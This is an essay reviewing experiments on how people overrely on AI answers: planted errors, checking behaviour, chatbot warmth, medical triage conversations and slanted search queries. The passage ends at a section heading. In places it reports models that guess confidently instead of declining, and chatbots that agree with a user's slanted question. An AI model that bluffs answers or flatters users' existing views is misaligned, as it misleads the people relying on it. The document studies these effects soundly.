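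The drop in suspended judgment is hard to interpret in the experiments without stakes. Wrong answers carried no penalty there, so people had nothing to lose by guessing or accepting the AI's answer. The researchers also counted blank boxes and random typing as suspended judgment. Some people without the AI may have simply been skipping questions, while those with the AI had an answer to type.

The conditions with stakes are a fairer test. A wrong answer cost as much as a right one earned, and "I don't know" cost nothing, so it paid to answer only if the answer was more than 50% likely to be right. Under this rule, people without the AI in Study 3 would have lost about three cents each over the six questions. People with it would have lost about 36 cents, a substantial loss for people whose basic pay was 30 pence.

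### Whether the participants should have known better

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain these results, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But whether a decision is sensible depends on what the person knows at the time, and the participants didn't know that the AI was unreliable. They never saw the model's name, and the paper describes no feedback on their answers, so they had to judge the AI by their general experience of such systems.

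Their experience may well have been good. When the team asked leading chatbots the same six questions in July 2026, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave an acceptable answer to five of them. People without AI got just over a quarter right. A person who assumed that the survey's assistant was about as good as a leading chatbot would have had good reason to follow it.

The confidence ratings also fit this account. With stakes, people who had the AI were well above 50% confident on average, so answering was usually the right choice given their confidence, but that confidence was too high. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest instead that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing whether, among equally confident people, those with AI are less willing to say "I don't know". The paper reports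 only average confidence for each group.

The right answers that people gave up are better evidence for the researchers' view. When nothing was at stake, people got 27.5% of the questions right without the AI and 9.2% with it, so some of them must have abandoned an answer they knew or could have worked out. That can still be reasonable, because someone who vaguely remembers a white uniform and then reads that it was yellow should probably doubt their memory. But people in Study 4 got twice as many right when money was at stake, with the same advice on the screen. So at least some of them knew enough to reject the advice but needed an incentive to do it.

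*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether people trust an AI's wrong answers only because they don't know it is unreliable. In the experiment, 123 students answered two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. Their instructions also warned them that the AI might be wrong and told them to think critically.

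In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's original answer. It persuaded 95% of people in the group where it had always been right, 80% where it had been right half the time and 61% where it had always been wrong. Yet people in the last group had just seen it get all four questions wrong, and they said afterwards that it was often incorrect, rating this at 5.6 out of 7. When a question has two options and an adviser that is always wrong disagrees with your first answer, the best response is to keep that answer.

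Ignorance can't explain why those people followed the adviser, but other things might. They were least sure about the fifth question, with an average confidence of 21%, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. Four errors are also not many. And unlike the people in the film experiments, these participants could discuss the adviser's reasons with it, so some may have judged the argument and ignored its source. That would have been hard to do well, since the adviser was about as persuasive when arguing for false answers (82%) as for true ones (76%). The instructions also didn't say that the adviser was an AI, so it isn't clear how much it mattered that it was one.

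Feedback made a large difference in the later work. Jones and colleagues report that, with feedback, people sided with a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. People could not tell which kind of model they had just by talking to it, so it seems unfair to expect that of the participants in the film experiments, who had only a sentence or two about a turtle to go on.

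Warnings alone seem to achieve little. UC Merced's *Study* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people made simulated life-or-death decisions with advice from a robot. The advice was random, and the researchers told participants that the robot had limited abilities and could be wrong. About two-thirds still changed their minds when it disagreed with them.

### Arguments over the word "surrender"

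Shaw and Nave call their finding cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as with a calculator. Many psychologists describe the mind as having a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave add AI as a System 3, outside the brain, which can either support the other two or replace them.

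Several findings fit the idea of surrender. People followed most of the wrong answers they saw, and in the third study they were as confident on puzzles where the AI was wrong as on those where it was right. In the first study, people who scored higher on a test of reasoning ability followed fewer wrong answers, which is expected if resisting the AI takes thought. People who trusted AI more followed more wrong answers, but participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have reported trusting AI because they had just relied on it.

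The experiments don't show how much people scrutinized the answers, because Shaw and Nave classify each case by its result. When people consulted the AI and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted following it as surrender (73.2% of cases), overriding it and getting the right answer as offloading (19.7%), and overriding it but still getting the puzzle wrong as a failed override (7.1%). Someone who works through the bat-and-ball puzzle, wrongly arrives at 10 cents, asks the AI to check and gets the same answer is counted as surrendering, even though they thought about the problem first. The figures also leave out anyone who copies a right answer without reading the puzzle.

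The measure of surrender is therefore close to an ordinary measure of overreliance. To show surrender as defined, researchers would need evidence of how people reached their answers, such as how long they spent, whether they reworked the sum or whether they could explain the answer afterwards. Shaw and Nave predict that people who surrender will give shorter justifications, but their experiments didn't ask for any.

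The results can also be explained without a System 3. People who often follow advice will do better when it is right and worse when it is wrong, even if it comes from a textbook with misprints in its answer key. Shaw and Nave did not include a group that got the same answers from a book or a person. Jones and colleagues did compare advisers, and found that people sided with an AI 83% of the time and with a human 65% of the time. But the human advisers were other participants, who may have argued less well. In another of their experiments, conversations with the AI were much more persuasive than its answer alone, which suggests people were responding to its arguments and not only to its authority.

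Little criticism of the idea has been published so far, and some of the most useful comes from people who broadly accept it. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that following AI advice is usually rational, which makes it hard to tell a loss of judgment from an efficient division of labour, so they used an AI that was nearly always wrong. Shaw and Nave acknowledge earlier criticism of two-system theories, including Keren and Schul's 2009 paper *Two is not always better than one*. If it is doubtful that the mind divides neatly into two systems, it's hard to see why adding a third would help.

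Shaw and Nave also write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a statistically better system may be the best policy. Wharton Executive Education (2026), from the business school where both of them work, likewise says that surrender isn't always harmful. This makes "surrender" a poor name. People don't usually say that a passenger has surrendered to a pilot, and using the same term for wise and careless decisions doesn't help much in distinguishing them.

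The third study partly tested this. Shaw and Nave reasoned that if people deferred because they thought the AI was accurate, feedback should weaken their deference. It did, and people given feedback overrode more than twice as many wrong answers. Shaw and Nave emphasise that these people still followed more than half of the wrong answers, but the study gave them very little opportunity to learn. If they consulted the AI on about half of the puzzles, as in the other two studies, they saw about three of its answers, one or two of which were wrong. Continuing to trust a familiar chatbot after one or two errors on trick questions isn't a clear sign of surrender.

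People with expert knowledge can also make the opposite mistake. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes evidence that doctors frequently dismiss correct suggestions from an AI in favour of their own first impressions. This seems better explained by people weighing the AI against how much they think they know than by a general tendency to defer to fluent machines. Doctors think they know a lot more about medicine than someone trying to remember a cartoon turtle thinks they know about cartoons.

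These experiments provide strong evidence of overreliance, but weaker evidence of a distinct mental state called surrender. The students most likely to have been in that state are those who sided with an adviser after seeing it fail four times.

### How realistic the planted errors are

An AI that gets half of a set of simple puzzles wrong, or is nearly always wrong about films, does not represent a good chatbot well. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) reproduces 2023 results from Hagendorff and colleagues on 150 new puzzles of the kind that Shaw and Nave used. ChatGPT-4 got 96% of them right, while 455 people got 38% right. So when Shaw and Nave ran their experiments, it would normally have been sensible to accept a chatbot's answer to such a puzzle without thinking it over.

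Shaw and Nave also planted an unusual kind of error, the tempting wrong answer, which people were least likely to notice. In Hagendorff's study, people who got a puzzle wrong mostly gave this answer. GPT-3, an early language model, gave it on 80% of the puzzles, but ChatGPT-4 almost never did, even on the few it got wrong. A chatbot's real mistakes on these puzzles might be stranger and easier to catch.

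If the AI had been right 96% of the time and people had behaved as they did in the first study, they would have got about 69% of the puzzles right (0.96 × 71.0 + 0.04 × 31.5). If they had always followed the AI, they would have got 96% right. Most of the difference comes from puzzles on which they never opened the chat. At a realistic error rate for these puzzles, people would get far more wrong by not using the AI than by believing its mistakes. Some may have wanted to solve the puzzles themselves, which is a good reason not to ask.

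Puzzles are an area where AI does well, and facts can be harder. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't have the right answer. Its test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, covers factual recall in areas such as law, health and business, and leaves out questions that have become too easy for current models. The company calls the resulting figure the hallucination rate:

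Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This formula leaves out right answers, so it doesn't give an overall error rate. A model that answered 99 out of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the last would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

The leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, it reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% and its Gemini 4 Argon 4%, so they usually decline to answer or give a partial answer when they would otherwise be wrong.

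To see what this means for a user, suppose that two models each get 65% of a set of hard questions right. This is close to the best results on the test, where the top score in early November was 68%. One has a hallucination rate of 59% and the other of 4%:

| | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Right, out of all full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that often guesses | 65% | 21% | 14% | 76% |
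| Model that rarely guesses | 65% | 1% | 34% | 98% |

Someone who always believes the first model will be wrong about a quarter of the time that it gives a full answer, but the same habit will rarely mislead someone who uses the second. Even the first model does much better than the AIs in the experiments, although Artificial Analysis selected its questions to be hard.

The film experiments are still relevant because they deliberately recreated the moment when a model lacks the right answer and gives an answer anyway. A model with a rate of 59% does this more often than not when it can't answer a hard question correctly. The experiments give a good idea of what people do then if they have nothing to check the answer against. They can't measure how often such moments occur in ordinary use, and people who extrapolate from them to AI use in general leave out that frequency.

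People might also catch more errors when half of the answers are wrong than when errors are rare, because they would have more chances to become suspicious. The students in Skitka's cockpit experiment often followed wrong recommendations from an aid that was 94% accurate, so the problem isn't limited to unrealistically bad machines.

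## Experiments in which people are free to check

People in the puzzle and film experiments had little to go on besides the AI's answer. At home they could search the web in seconds, so overreliance might be mostly a product of the laboratory. Whether people also overrely on AI outside the laboratory depends on how often they check its answers and what they find.

People rarely open an AI's sources when nobody asks them to. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked on one of its main cited sources in about 1% of visits. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study of several chatbots. On every platform, participants hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the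 time, yet they remained highly satisfied.

Not checking the sources can be sensible when little is at stake. To find out whether people miss errors they could have caught, researchers have to know which answers are wrong.

### A chatbot with a search button

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot running GPT-4.1. Three of the six answers, chosen at random, were wrong. A button on the page opened Google's results for the question, and participants could also message the chatbot or use any other website or AI tool. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

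The team wrote most of the questions themselves, looking for ones that chatbots get wrong. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer is the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot answered the mosquito, which kills by spreading disease. Another was which non-primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Bottlenose dolphins did so in a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous.

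Most participants either always checked or never did. Of the 199, 82 visited ordinary (non-AI) websites for every question, 63 for none, and 54 for some. Only about 1% of the ordinary pages that participants opened came from links the chatbot gave them.

Yazan and colleagues conclude that the decision to check depends mainly on the user, and their regression supports this. The estimated variance between people in visiting ordinary websites is 28.5, compared with the standard 3.3 for chance variation in this kind of model. Differences between people therefore account for about 90% of the variation that the model's other factors leave unexplained (28.5/31.8).

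Participants described themselves as more selective than this. In an open question at the end, 115 said they checked some answers and not others. Only 54 people visited ordinary websites some of the time, so at least 61 of those 115 had visited them either every time or never. Some may have been thinking of other AI tools, but the mismatch is another reason to be cautious about people's own accounts of how they check.

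The chatbot's accuracy did not significantly affect whether people checked, so they weren't reserving their checks for the answers that needed them. This makes the all-or-nothing pattern less strange, because if six trivia answers look equally plausible and matter equally, people have as much reason to check one as any other.

Participants also had little to gain from checking. They earned £12.50 an hour plus 10p per question. Yazan and colleagues describe the 10p in one place as payment for answering and in another as a reward for accuracy. Even if it was for accuracy, perfectly checking an answer with a 50% chance of being wrong would earn an extra 5p on average, or about 14 seconds' pay at the hourly rate. People who never checked may just have valued their time, and those who always did were probably conscientious or curious.

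A habit that persists across six similar questions in one sitting may not be a lasting trait. Chapekis and colleagues' data cover a month of real searches, and the same calculation for clicking on a search result gives about 44% instead of 90%. Clicking on a result isn't the same as checking an answer, but the lower figure suggests that people are less rigid in daily life. Yazan's sample may also be unusual, because most people who started the survey quit when they learned they had to install the extension.

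### Trust and doubts about the chatbot

People who reported more trust in chatbots were less likely to visit other sources and more likely to message the chatbot they already had. Trust raised their accuracy when the chatbot was right and lowered it when the chatbot was wrong. People who thought a question was hard for the chatbot showed the opposite pattern.

The table converts the regression estimates into odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Each figure shows how the odds changed for someone who scored one standard deviation higher. An asterisk marks statistically significant results.

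| Higher score on | Odds of a right answer when the chatbot was right | Odds of a right answer when the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | × 1.72* | × 0.69* |
| Difficulty of the question for the chatbot | × 0.21* | × 2.48* |
| Familiarity with the topic | × 1.42* | × 0.64* |
| Knowledge of AI terms | × 0.86 | × 1.51* |
| Confidence in the final answer | × 1.06 | × 1.46* |

For someone with a 50% chance of being right, the extra trust would raise that chance to about 63% when the chatbot was right and lower it to about 41% when the chatbot was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out in the experiment, and trust had no significant effect on overall accuracy. With a more accurate chatbot, the same trust would probably have improved people's accuracy.

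Familiarity with the topic had an effect in the same direction as trust, which is surprising because people who know a subject should be better at catching mistakes in it. But participants rated their familiarity at only around two on a seven-point scale for every question. Perhaps someone who has vaguely heard of elephants recognising themselves in mirrors feels familiar with the topic and is more willing to believe the wrong answer.

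The large effect of difficulty is harder to interpret. Participants rated how hard a question was for the chatbot after answering it, when many had already looked the answer up. Someone who found a website that contradicted the chatbot would naturally conclude that the question was hard for it, so the disagreement may have caused the rating, rather than the other way round. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after seeing all six of the chatbot's answers. Yazan and colleagues treat it as a measure of existing attitudes, but seeing those answers, half of which were wrong, could have changed participants' attitudes.

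### What people found when they checked

Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites did not predict higher accuracy. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people anchored on the chatbot's answer and accepted the first source that agreed with it. That may be true, but everyone saw the chatbot's answer first, so the experiment can't test it. A test would need to show some people the websites first.

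Another, simpler explanation is that checking probably caught few of the chatbot's errors. For each question, the team chose the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question was which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. The answer key had Colombia and the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela, but a Wikipedia article also ranks Venezuela above Colombia. A participant who checked that article would have become more confident in the wrong answer.

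One of the chatbot's "wrong" answers was defensible. To the question of when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, it answered 2000, when Estonia gave such access a legal basis. The answer key lists 2009, for France. Yazan and colleagues acknowledge that 2000 would be right if the question were about a declaration of the right. A participant who found 2000 on two websites and agreed with the chatbot overrelied on it by the outcome-graded measure, but did quite well by a strategy-graded one.

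Other experiments suggest that checking does not guarantee accuracy. Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025), in *Blending Queries and Conversations*, gave people both a search engine and a chatbot. People used more ways of verifying answers when they used both tools, but verifying an answer was not significantly correlated with getting it right. Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online for information about false or misleading news articles made people 18–22% more likely to rate the articles as true.

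In Yazan's experiment, people who consulted further AI tools were more accurate, and the team suggests this as a strategy for users. The evidence doesn't support that advice, because participants chose whether to consult another AI. Those who did may have been more careful or better at searching, and might have done just as well without the extra tools.

Yazan and colleagues partly tested whether consulting a second AI makes people more accurate. People who generally opened more AI pages were more accurate than people who opened fewer. But on questions where people opened more AI pages than they usually did, they were no more accurate than usual. If consulting a second AI improved accuracy, it should have helped on those questions.

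That second comparison isn't conclusive either. About 59% of participants never opened another AI tool, so they contribute nothing to it. The others may have opened one mainly for hard questions, which would hide any benefit. The link with accuracy was also significant only when the original chatbot was right, so even if it were causal, it would mostly show that a second AI stops people from abandoning right answers, not that it helps them catch wrong ones. Researchers could settle the matter by showing a second AI's answer to a random half of participants.

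The experiment also had no group without a chatbot and no group that was unable to check. The regression implies that, on a typical question, an average user of the neutral version was right about 70% of the time when the chatbot was right and 23% of the time when the chatbot was wrong. Guessing among four options would give 25%. This shows that overreliance can persist when people are free to check, but not how much checking reduced it or how many of the wrong answers people would have reached through Google alone. In earlier work on medical questions, Kim and colleagues did include a group without AI. People in that group checked more and scored higher than people who had AI.

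### The effect of a warm tone

Yazan and colleagues also randomly gave some participants a warm version of the chatbot. Its answers began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended by offering to explore the topic further. The team made them by rewriting the neutral chatbot's answers, so the facts were the same. The table gives the warm version's effect on the odds of each outcome, compared with the neutral version.

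| Outcome | Effect of the warm version | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was wrong | × 2.05 | .030 |
| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was right | × 1.93 | .057 |
| Agreeing with the chatbot, all questions | × 1.60 | .077 |
| Choosing the right answer when the chatbot was wrong | × 0.75 | .347 |
| Choosing the right answer, all questions | × 1.20 | .225 |

When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more if it was warm, an effect significant at the usual threshold of .05. Warmth had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the chatbot overall or on how often they were right.

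Each question had three wrong options, so people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. The warm tone may therefore have increased agreement with the chatbot's wrong answers mainly by moving people from one mistake to another, which would not lower accuracy. It may also have reduced accuracy by an amount too small for the study to detect.

Warmth had almost as large an effect when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, so the estimates don't support Yazan and colleagues' emphasis on warmth mattering specifically when it was wrong. One result falls just below the significance threshold and the other just above it, which is not evidence that they differ. If warmth does anything here, it probably makes people slightly more likely to agree with the chatbot whatever it says. A p-value of .030 is also not very convincing when it is the only significant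 result among several tests of warmth.

The team also describes the effect as subconscious, partly because only seven people mentioned the chatbot's tone when explaining how they decided whether to trust it. Four of those seven said the tone put them off. But people leave many things out of a short answer, so this doesn't show that the others were unaware of it.

Other experiments on warmth give mixed results. In an experiment with 2,400 people in six countries, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) found that features such as a name, an informal style and a warmer manner made a chatbot seem more human but did not raise trust everywhere (*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*). *I am here for you* (2025) found that adolescents rated a warmer chatbot somewhat higher on trust than a plainer one (3.95 compared with 3.64), but not significantly higher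 on helpfulness.

Warmth may cause more trouble through its effect on the model. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to write more warmly and then tested them on factual and medical questions. The models' error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, although their scores on standard tests of general ability barely changed. A warm chatbot could therefore mislead people more often even if its tone had no effect on their judgment. Yazan's experiment couldn't detect this problem because both versions of the chatbot gave the same answers.

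### AI search compared with ordinary search

Unlike Yazan's experiment, an earlier one included a group that used only a search engine, so it gives a better idea of what people gain and lose by using AI. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to choose delivery vehicles. In each of five tasks, participants decided which of two SUVs had more cargo space relative to its length. They were randomly given either an ordinary search engine or an AI search tool running GPT-3.5, the best OpenAI model available to the researchers in spring 2023.

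The first four tasks were easy for the AI. In the fifth, it tended to give a Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomier vehicle look like the smaller one.

| | Ordinary search | AI search |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average number of queries per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Right choices, first four tasks | 92% | 95% |
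| Right choices, fifth task | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of five | 3.10 | 4.41 |

On the fifth task, 51 people used AI search. The 24 who got a right answer from it chose correctly, and the 27 who got a wrong answer chose incorrectly. They could have asked up to ten questions, but nobody who got a wrong answer questioned the figures. Afterwards, the AI search users rated their results as no less reliable than users of ordinary search rated theirs.

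Whether people chose correctly depended on how they had asked. Most of those who got a wrong answer from a single query had pasted in the question from the instructions, while people who rephrased it tended to get a right answer. All 11 people who sent four or more queries chose correctly, but they weren't catching errors, since every answer they received was right. Over the five tasks, people with AI search had learned to put more of the problem into each query. This was a sensible approach that saved time on the first four tasks but led many of them to the wrong answer on the fifth.

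Whether AI search was worth using depends on how common such questions are and how much a mistake matters. If one task in ten were like the fifth, and the two tools were equally accurate on the rest, AI search would save 180 minutes over 100 tasks but lead to 4.6 more wrong choices. It would be worth using if a wrong choice were less bad than losing about 39 minutes, which might be true for someone choosing between two films but not for someone actually choosing a van.

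The participants were also less free to check than people usually are. The AI tool showed no sources and couldn't hold a conversation, so the main way to check was to ask it again. NIM's *How Generative AI Is Transforming Consumer Decision Making* describes a larger experiment in which 1,503 Americans used either ChatGPT or Google to choose a smartphone or theme park, and could visit any other website. Yazan and colleagues, summarising what seems to be the same experiment, report that ChatGPT users visited fewer other sites but did no worse. One would expect this if ChatGPT was usually right on those tasks.

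A second experiment by Spatharioti's team, with 120 people, suggests that checking isn't just a fixed habit. Everyone used an AI search tool, but for some people it highlighted in red any measurement the model had given with low confidence. On the task where the AI tended to be wrong, 26% of people without highlights chose correctly, compared with 53% and 58% in two groups that saw them.

The number of follow-up queries explains most of this. Among people who put the whole comparison into their first query, 2 in 19 asked a useful follow-up without highlights, whether the AI was right or wrong. With highlights, 5 in 24 did so when the AI was right and 15 in 31 when it was wrong. So people checked selectively once they had a reason to doubt a particular number.

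Checking also worked much better than in Yazan's experiment, where a second source often repeated the chatbot's mistake. In this experiment, the researchers had given the AI the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the difficult task, so asking again would usually produce the right figure. Neither experiment can show how often checking works in ordinary use, because the researchers had largely determined what a check would find.

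### How medical advice gets lost in conversation

Even when an AI can answer a question correctly, its users may not get the right answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had written and reviewed the cases, so the researchers knew the right answers.

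The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, any method they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the models the full written cases, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of people using AI, which implies that a little under half of the control group's answers included a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

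Bean and colleagues traced how the information got lost by looking at what the models said during the conversations.

| | At least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Models given the full written case | 94.9% |
| Models in conversation with participants | 66–73%, depending on the model |
| Participants' final answers, after using a model | Under 34.5% |

The first drop came partly because people left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, though in seven of these the person mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to suggest. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care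 and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Doctors are trained to prevent this kind of loss. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that in medicine, the doctor taking the patient's history is responsible for drawing out the relevant facts. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. An AI that is given the complete case in a test doesn't have to draw out these facts.

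The second drop came from suggestions that participants didn't take up. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were relevant, so they chose barely better than they would have by picking at random from the models' suggestions.

Much of the second drop could come from people listing fewer conditions than the models suggested. If a model suggests 2.21 conditions, one of them relevant, a person who copies 1.33 of them at random will include the relevant one about 60% of the time. Since the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, random copying would put one in about 41% of answers, not far above the rate people achieved. They had been asked to name every relevant condition and lost no marks for wrong ones, so copying the whole list would have been the best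 policy under this scoring. A worried patient, though, has good reason to want one likely explanation instead of several possible ones.

Failing to follow a correct suggestion is underreliance by definition, but it was hardly unreasonable when two-thirds of the suggestions were wrong and most participants lacked the medical knowledge to tell which were right. One person found a clever way to check, which was to hold back some symptoms and later use them to test the conditions the model suggested. This could help catch a wrong answer, but it also gives the model less information.

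These results don't show that AI is worse than a search engine for someone who is ill. The participants were reading about symptoms they didn't have, for a flat payment of £2.25, and may have forgotten details that a person in pain would mention. The models also date from 2024. OpenAI has since launched ChatGPT Health, which *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes as a first point of contact for people with symptoms.

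Better medical knowledge alone wouldn't have helped people name the right condition, since the models already did so about 95% of the time when given the full case. A newer model would have to ask better questions and make it clearer which of its suggestions to take seriously. Tests with simulated patients may not show whether it does. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with an AI playing the patient, the AI named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and its scores on individual cases didn't predict how real people did on them.

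### What free choice adds and what it confounds

Researchers who plant errors in an AI's answers can choose questions to suit each person. In an experiment with 420 students after exclusions, Jones and colleagues had the AI contradict the correct answer that each student was most confident in (95% on average), so the students' uncertainty couldn't explain any change of mind. But such experiments can't show whether people would have looked the answer up, asked in a way that avoided the error, or left out something the AI needed to know.

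Experiments that give people more freedom can show all of this, but their results are harder to explain. Yazan's experiment randomized only the chatbot's accuracy and warmth. People who checked differed from people who didn't, and those who visited several websites may have done so because the first one confused them. People may also check unwelcome answers more carefully than welcome ones, but an experiment with questions about mosquitoes and tigers is unlikely to reveal this.

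One solution is to assign the method of checking at random, but people may drop out. *Althea* (2026) describes a trial in which people judged claims using one of two chatbots, their own searches or no help. At a follow-up, the self-search group was right 77.1% of the time, compared with about 58% for the chatbot groups and 49.3% for people without help. However, only 45.8% of the self-search group completed the follow-up, compared with 67–75% of the others. If the dropouts had scored 49.3%, the same as people without help, the self-search group's average would have been 62%, and most of its advantage over the chatbot groups would have disappeared.

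Another solution is to leave people free to check but randomly encourage some of them to do it. Suppose a reminder raises the share of people who check from 40% to 70%, and raises accuracy from 50% to 56%. If the reminder affects accuracy only through checking, the extra 30% of people who checked account for the whole six-point gain, so checking raised their accuracy by 20 points on average (6/0.30). A reminder that also made people suspicious of the AI would change some answers without any checking, and the calculation would then overestimate or underestimate the effect of checking.

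## Experiments on leading questions and agreeable answers

A user who asks about only one side of an issue can check every claim in an AI's answer, find them all true and still end up with a one-sided picture. Confirmation bias can shape the wording of the question, and an AI that tends to agree with its user can then add to that bias.

### How a belief can come back stronger

Suppose two people wonder whether caffeine is good for them. One is 60% sure that it is and asks a chatbot about the health benefits. The other is 40% sure and asks about the health risks. The chatbot gives each of them three true findings of the kind they asked for.

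Suppose also that a finding picked at random from the research would be favourable 60% of the time if caffeine is good for people on balance, and 40% of the time if it is bad. Someone who treats three favourable findings as a random sample will multiply their odds by 1.5 (0.60/0.40) for each one:

Odds after the answer = (0.60/0.40) × 1.5³ = 5.06, which is a probability of 83.5%

By the same reasoning, the confidence of the person who asked about risks drops from 40% to 16.5%. The gap between the two people has grown from 20 points to 67. If the first person asks for more benefits and gets three more, their confidence will rise to 94%.

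The chatbot hasn't told either of them anything false, but they forget that they chose which findings to see. A request for benefits produces a list of benefits whether or not caffeine is good on balance, so the list should have left the first person at 60%. Asking about one side can be reasonable, as when someone with an irregular heartbeat asks only about risks, but it's a mistake to judge caffeine as a whole from the answer. A question about caffeine's effects on health leaves room for both benefits and risks.

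### Narrow search terms

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, tested the steps of this loop in 21 studies with 9,906 people. To see whether beliefs affect wording, they asked 768 people for their views on six topics and for a search term they would use to learn more. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis then rated which way, if either, each term leaned. The share of terms that leaned ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus.

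To test whether wording affects beliefs, the researchers randomly assigned other people one of two opposite search terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", and asked for their views after they had searched Google. In another experiment, 774 people read ChatGPT's answers to the same kind of opposite queries. The effects in the table are in standard deviations, so 0.5 means that the two groups' average beliefs differed by half the typical spread between people.

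| Topic | Correlation between people's beliefs and their own search terms | Effect of opposite terms, Google | Effect of opposite terms, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine and health | 0.13 | 1.08 | – |
| Future gas prices | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Coronavirus and the economy | 0.24 | 0.50 | Not tested |
| Bitcoin and society | 0.21 | 0.69 | Not tested |

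The paper's figure for caffeine with ChatGPT is unusable because it doesn't match the significance level printed beside it. The other three figures show that a chatbot's answer can reflect the slant of the reader's question, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view. Google and ChatGPT were tested in separate experiments, so the table can't show which has the larger effect.

The search term could also have acted as a hint about what to believe. To test this, Leung and Urminsky showed 251 people identical results under different search terms about caffeine. Beliefs didn't differ between the terms, so the results themselves probably caused the effect.

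These experiments probably overstate what happens in daily life, because everyone in them had to use a slanted term. In a more realistic test, 751 people gave their views on caffeine and then searched Google, using either their own term or a broad one that the researchers supplied. Among people who used their own term, someone who started one point higher on the scale finished 0.64 points higher on average. With the broad term, the figure was 0.55. The researchers could trace only 0.045 of the 0.64, about 7%, to the direction of the search term. People mostly kept their views for other reasons, such as what they already knew about coffee.

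Few people seem to search this way on purpose. In one study, 713 people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. The correlation between their beliefs and the wording of their searches was 0.34, but only 8% said they had picked their search term to confirm what they believed. Excluding those people barely changed the correlation. Some of the others may not have noticed or admitted this motive, but people also commonly search for a risk because they are worried about it.

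A slanted search can affect what people do as well as what they say. In a laboratory experiment, 346 Dutch students searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who searched for benefits, 52% took the caffeinated version, compared with 36% of those who searched for risks.

### Broader answers as a remedy

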